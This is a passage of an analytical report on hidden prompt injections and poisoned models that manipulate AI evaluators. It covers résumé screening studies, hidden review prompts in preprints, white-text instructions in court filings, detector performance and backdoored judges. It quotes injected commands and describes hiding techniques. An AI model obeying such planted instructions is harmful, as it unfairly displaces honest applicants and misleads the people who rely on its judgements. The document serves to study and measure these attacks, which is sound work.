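Microsoft and others use the word "poisoning" because the planted text persists, which means that more than one decision may be wrong. But persistence comes in degrees. A planted note may last an hour or a year, and a hidden command in a CV also persists for as long as the employer keeps the file. Persistence can only separate poisoning from decision manipulation if it means affecting cases other than the one that contains the text. Even then, the same term would cover both a retrieved page and a poisoned model, which is also the drawback of Hershkovitz's broad definition.

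Drawing the line at the model's weights separates data poisoning from decision manipulation more sharply, and an investigator can test a case by emptying the store, clearing the memory and switching off search. The drawback is that "decision manipulation" can sound like a problem with a single funding application. A funder that finds a false passage in its store can keep its model, but it has to recheck every application for which the system retrieved that passage.

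## When a changed output changes a decision

Injected text or a poisoned model can change a grant application's score without changing the funding decision, because the decision also depends on a cut-off, a budget and often a person's judgement. Rechecking the affected applications may therefore not change any grants.

### From score to outcome

Suppose a hidden sentence raises any application's score by $d$ and the funder's cut-off is $c$. The sentence changes the decision only if the control score lies between $c - d$ and $c$. If $F(s)$ is the share of applications that score below $s$, the share that the sentence could flip is

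$$F(c) - F(c - d)$$

If 60 of 1,000 applications score at least 6.5 but less than 7, a half-point rise could change the decision on only those 60. Most applicants who added the sentence would gain nothing from it, because they would have passed anyway or would still fall short.

With a fixed number of grants, each applicant who gets in by manipulation pushes somebody else out, so one altered document changes two outcomes.

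A human reader can overrule the model, but this helps only the applicants whose documents the person reads. The "la Caixa" Foundation had two people check each rejection that its model proposed, which protects honest applicants whom the model underrates. If an employer instead has a model pick ten résumés out of 500 for a recruiter to read, the recruiter may well notice that one of those candidates cheated, but never sees the résumé of the honest candidate whom the cheater pushed into eleventh place.

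### When several candidates use the same trick

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested how much a candidate gains from injecting text into a résumé when rivals do it too. They had two models rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job, with and without injected text. In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, five candidates had ten years and the rest had the minimum.

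The injected text was a single sentence that added no qualifications to the résumé. One version described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. The other was a command to classify the candidate as superior to all others, whatever the résumé contained. The table shows how many places a candidate gained on average when only that candidate used the sentence.

| Candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o mini, praise | GPT-4o mini, command |
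|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten similar candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, in the mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced, in the mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten similar candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so the average gain cannot exceed 4.5 places. DeepSeek's average gain was close to that limit with both sentences, so a line of empty praise usually moved a candidate to the top or very near it.

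Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation works best among similar candidates, and three of the four columns support this. The exception is the command on DeepSeek, where the average gain across the mixed pool was 4.2 places, slightly more than among similar candidates. Baxi and colleagues also write that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates the DeepSeek result. The five less experienced candidates started with an average rank no worse than eighth, so their average gain of 6.5 places moved them to an average of 1.5 or better. With this model and command, a candidate with half the experience routinely beat all five stronger rivals.

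GPT-4o mini's average gain from praise among similar candidates, one of the smaller figures, is doubtful. It was 0.638 places, but the candidate's rank improved in only 7.4% of rounds. A candidate can rise at most nine places in a list of ten, so nearly all of those improvements would have to be jumps from last to first.

The gains shrank as more candidates used the sentence. Among similar candidates on DeepSeek, they approached zero once about eight of the ten did so. Part of this decline is arithmetic. Imagine a model that always ranks candidates with the sentence above those without it. If $k$ of ten similar candidates use the sentence, each gains on average

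$$\frac{10 - k}{2}$$

places, and each honest candidate loses $k/2$. If the employer interviews the top three, the chances of an interview are as follows:

| Candidates using the sentence | Average places gained by each | Chance of interview with the sentence | Chance of interview without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 30% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 60% | 0% |
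| 8 | 1 | 38% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 30% | – |

The hypothetical model follows the sentence every time, yet the benefit to each manipulator falls to zero. Shrinking gains therefore don't show that a model has become more resistant to manipulation. Honest candidates still lose any chance of an interview once three rivals cheat.

DeepSeek's results fell faster than this arithmetic predicts. When eight of the ten candidates were manipulators, more than half of the eight should still have moved up if the model fully obeyed them, but almost none did. The model may give less weight to a claim that most candidates make, though Baxi and colleagues did not test this.

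They also did not model shortlisting or human review, so their figures measure rankings, not hiring decisions. The résumés shared one template and differed mainly in years of experience, so the models had little else to compare. With more varied résumés, a single sentence might affect the ranking less.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The outcome of such a contest depends on how many real candidates manipulate their résumés. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden text in 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ, with personal details removed. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

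The team built two detectors. The first applies fixed rules to the PDF to find text that is smaller than 4 points, nearly the same colour as the background, or barely visible on the rendered page. A language model then classifies each suspicious passage as attempted manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. The second detector gives the rendered pages and the extracted text to a model that can read images, and prompts it to identify any extracted text that isn't visible on the page.

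Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés from the matching product. The second detector often ran out of time on very long résumés. Researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Verdict | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image-based detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
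| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. For the rule-based detector, it is

$$\frac{517 + 0.6 \times 276}{517 + 276} \approx 86\%$$

and for the image-based one it is about 93%. The team used the rule-based detector for the full count because it would cost about $20 to run on all the résumés, compared with $2,680 for the other. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the matching product and 0.91% in the tracking systems.

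Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but their checks don't establish that. If 14% of the flags are wrong, the confirmed rate is nearer 0.9%. The rate could also be higher, because finding nothing in 100 unflagged résumés is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or some 1,800 missed cases among the 61,151. That is more than twice as many as the two detectors found. The team hand-checked only résumés from the matching product, so the detector's precision on the older files is unknown. About 1% is a reasonable central estimate, but the true rate could be further above it than below.

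Over 90% of the flagged résumés hid extra data, most often a list of skills, and contained no instruction to a model. This data injection made up 90.5% of the cases in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems. Other candidates hid work experience, credentials or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applying those percentages to the counts gives about 139 résumés with commands, or one in 1,400. The commands ranged from "Hire Me" to combinations of several tricks, and none contained the meaningless strings that automated searches for attacks produce.

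Software that looks for commands therefore misses most of what candidates hide. In a test set of 10,000 résumés with 100 confirmed cases, two general-purpose prompt-injection detectors, PromptGuard and PromptArmor, caught only 5 and 7 cases respectively. A third, DataSentinel, caught 87 but flagged so many clean résumés that fewer than 1% of its flags were correct.

In the tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Yet Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article from Duke University, describes a trend that is "accelerating quickly" and a sevenfold rise in numbers over those 17 months. Both can be true if the platform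 received roughly ten times as many résumés at the end as at the start, in which case the number of manipulated résumés grew while their share fell.

Candidates were already hiding keywords in 2019, presumably to get past software that searched for matching terms, so the practice did not begin with language models.

The study measures attempts and does not measure who got a job. The résumés came without any record of the employers' decisions, and the team did not test whether the hidden text worked on live systems, to avoid harming applicants. Kingery reports that people make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, notes that applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text, so some cases may not have been deliberate attempts.

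### Estimating how many decisions changed

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{altered decisions} = \text{cases} \times \text{share manipulated} \times \text{flip rate}$$

The upward flip rate covers only applications that the model would otherwise reject, so those are the cases to count. Suppose the funder's model would reject 8,000 applications, 1% of them contain the same hidden command, and the command flips 14% of rejections. The estimate is

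$$8{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.14 \approx 11$$

If human reviewers then catch half of the flips, between five and six remain.

It is tempting to take the 1% from hireEZ and multiply it by a flip rate from an experiment with hidden commands. The result would be meaningless, because the 1% consists mostly of hidden skills and experience, which work differently from commands and may succeed more or less often. Each kind of text needs its own flip rate. If $n$ is the number of cases, $m$ the share that contains each kind of text and $f$ its flip rate, then

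$$\text{altered decisions} = n\,(m_{\text{command}} f_{\text{command}} + m_{\text{data}} f_{\text{data}})$$

The résumé experiment by Mu and colleagues shows how much this matters. Without any defence, hidden commands raised the ratings of 30.6% of candidates and hidden keywords raised 16.3%. Take 1,000 résumés with hidden text in the same proportions as at hireEZ, so that 68 contain commands and 932 contain data. Suppose that all the data consists of keywords and that every raised rating changes a decision. Using the rate for commands throughout gives 306 altered decisions, while using the two rates separately gives

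$$68 \times 0.306 + 932 \times 0.163 \approx 173$$

The second figure is better but still not an estimate for real employers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many screening systems first sort résumés into fields and match keywords, which could make hidden skills more effective and commands less effective than in a test of language models alone. Some hidden lists may also repeat skills already visible in the résumé, so they might change nothing.

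The three numbers also depend on one another. In the experiments by Baxi and colleagues, the benefit of the injected sentence fell as more candidates used it, so a flip rate measured with one manipulator is too high for a pool with eight. Candidates who manipulate may also differ from those who don't. If they mostly cheat when they expect to fall just short, more of them will be close to the cut-off than in a random sample of candidates, which raises the flip rate.

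Nobody seems to have measured all three numbers in the same system. A recruitment platform could measure them without affecting any applicant by rescoring past résumés with the hidden text removed and comparing the results with the original shortlists.

### Hidden prompts in preprints

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden prompts instructing AI tools to give them good reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science.

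In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers on the same preprint site, arXiv, and none on four others. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The remaining three contained detailed instructions for the review, listing four outstanding strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin regards 18 as a minimum, since authors could insert a prompt into the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper.

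Some authors defended the practice as a trap. Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so a hidden prompt could affect only a reviewer who was breaking the rules. A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the papers called the practice a counter to "lazy reviewers", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

Lin replies that a real trap would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author, for example by instructing the model to review a completely different paper. All 18 prompts were instead instructions to treat the paper favourably. A prompt that produces an ordinary-looking positive review also works poorly as a trap, because the author can't tell that AI wrote the review.

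*Publication Ethics*, from the machine-learning conference ICML, answers the defence with an analogy to bribery. An author who offers a reviewer a bribe commits misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. ICML classifies prompts that seek a good review as misconduct and allows prompts whose only purpose is to detect AI use.

The closest evidence of an effect on real decisions comes from ICML 2025, but it does not show that a hidden prompt changed any decision. After deciding which papers to accept, the organisers found hidden prompts in a handful of accepted ones. They kept those papers in the conference because it was about a week away and they considered rejection too severe a penalty. They have not published whether any reviewer of those papers used a language model, or what the reviews would have been without the prompt. The papers may have been good enough to be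 accepted anyway. *Publish to Perish (2025)* describes a simple test of a prompt from one of the preprints, in which the model gave the paper a very high rating even without the prompt.

Hidden prompts can, however, influence reviews that people submit. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ICML 2026 organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling a language model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. This allowed them to detect 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to the reviewers.

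The phrases show that some reviewers give papers to a model and submit its output without removing what the hidden text added. Output influenced by an author's hidden prompt could reach a conference in the same way. However, the phrases did not favour any paper, so they don't show that a hidden request for praise would have worked equally well.

Such traps can also mislead honest reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes a reviewer for another conference, NeurIPS, who found hidden prompts in a paper and initially rejected it because he thought the authors had planted them. He changed his mind after finding prompts in a second paper. The hidden text briefly changed his verdict by offending him rather than by changing a model's output.

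### Hidden text in court filings

Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* recounts that on 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, penalised two lawyers for hidden text in a claim worth about R$842,500. The text, white on a white background, instructed any AI to answer the petition superficially and not to challenge its documents. Staff discovered it while processing the claim through Galileu, an AI system the court uses to help draft rulings. The court fined the lawyers about $16,000 and reported them to the bar association, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

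The hidden text did not decide the case, because the defendant never responded and the worker won by default. The wording may have been meant for the defendant's lawyers as much as for the court, since the defendant normally answers a petition and challenges its documents.

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case about access to health records, Matthew Elliott represented himself and hid instructions in his filings, in white 3-point type, telling any AI model to agree with him. The court did not use AI. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court noticed unusual white space on the page. Elliott hid more text in later filings.

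On 6 August 2026, Judge Walter Spader Jr. withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring paper filings to the court. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes this as apparently the first US decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court. Spader compared the hidden text to a private communication with the judge, which the other party can neither see nor answer. He held that the attempt deserved a sanction whether or not it worked, as an analysis on the legal site Mondaq explains, and he cited the Brazilian ruling in support.

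Elliott told Koebler that the text was an "audit" of the court's systems. This explanation has the same weakness as the honeypot defence, because an audit would have needed only a harmless marker, not an instruction to take his side.

Again, the hidden text did not change any ruling on the merits. The judge had read a printed copy of the motion and denied it. The only decision that the hidden text demonstrably affected was the decision to punish Elliott.

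These cases are a poor guide to how often manipulation succeeds, because they became public when someone found the hidden text. If hidden text changes a close decision and nobody looks for it, the file shows only an acceptance. To prove that a decision changed, an investigator would need control runs on the same model and evidence that the person in charge relied on its output. In the Connecticut case, the printed copy made it easy to determine whether that person had relied on the output.

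### One altered document or a poisoned evaluator

A poisoned evaluator reaches far more applications than one hidden command does, but how many outcomes change depends on what the poisoning does.

Suppose, as before, that the funder's model would reject 8,000 applications and that a half-point rise flips 14% of rejections. If 1% of these applicants use a hidden command with that effect, about 11 decisions change. If poisoning raises every application's score by half a point, about 1,120 change. But if the funder awards a fixed number of grants, raising all scores equally keeps the ranking the same and changes no decisions. An attacker would do better to poison the model in favour of one university. If that university sent 400 of the 8,000 applications and 14% of those flipped, 56 decisions would change. With a fixed number of grants, up to 56 applicants from elsewhere would then lose theirs.

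A backdoor like the one in Tong and colleagues' poisoned judge has a narrower reach, because only documents with the trigger benefit. If only one applicant to the funder knew the trigger, the backdoor would do no more immediate damage than a successful hidden command, but that applicant could reuse it every year until somebody replaced the model.

Altered documents can also affect many decisions if enough people submit them. Lin found nearly identical prompts in different preprints, and Chen told Kingery that videos and free templates now teach job seekers how to hide text. If thousands of candidates copy a template that works on a popular model, they could distort shortlists at every employer that uses that model. But each candidate still has to alter a document, and an employer who inspects the files can find the text. With a poisoned evaluator, an honest applicant can lose a grant even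 if nobody tampered with any application in that round, and inspecting the files would reveal nothing.
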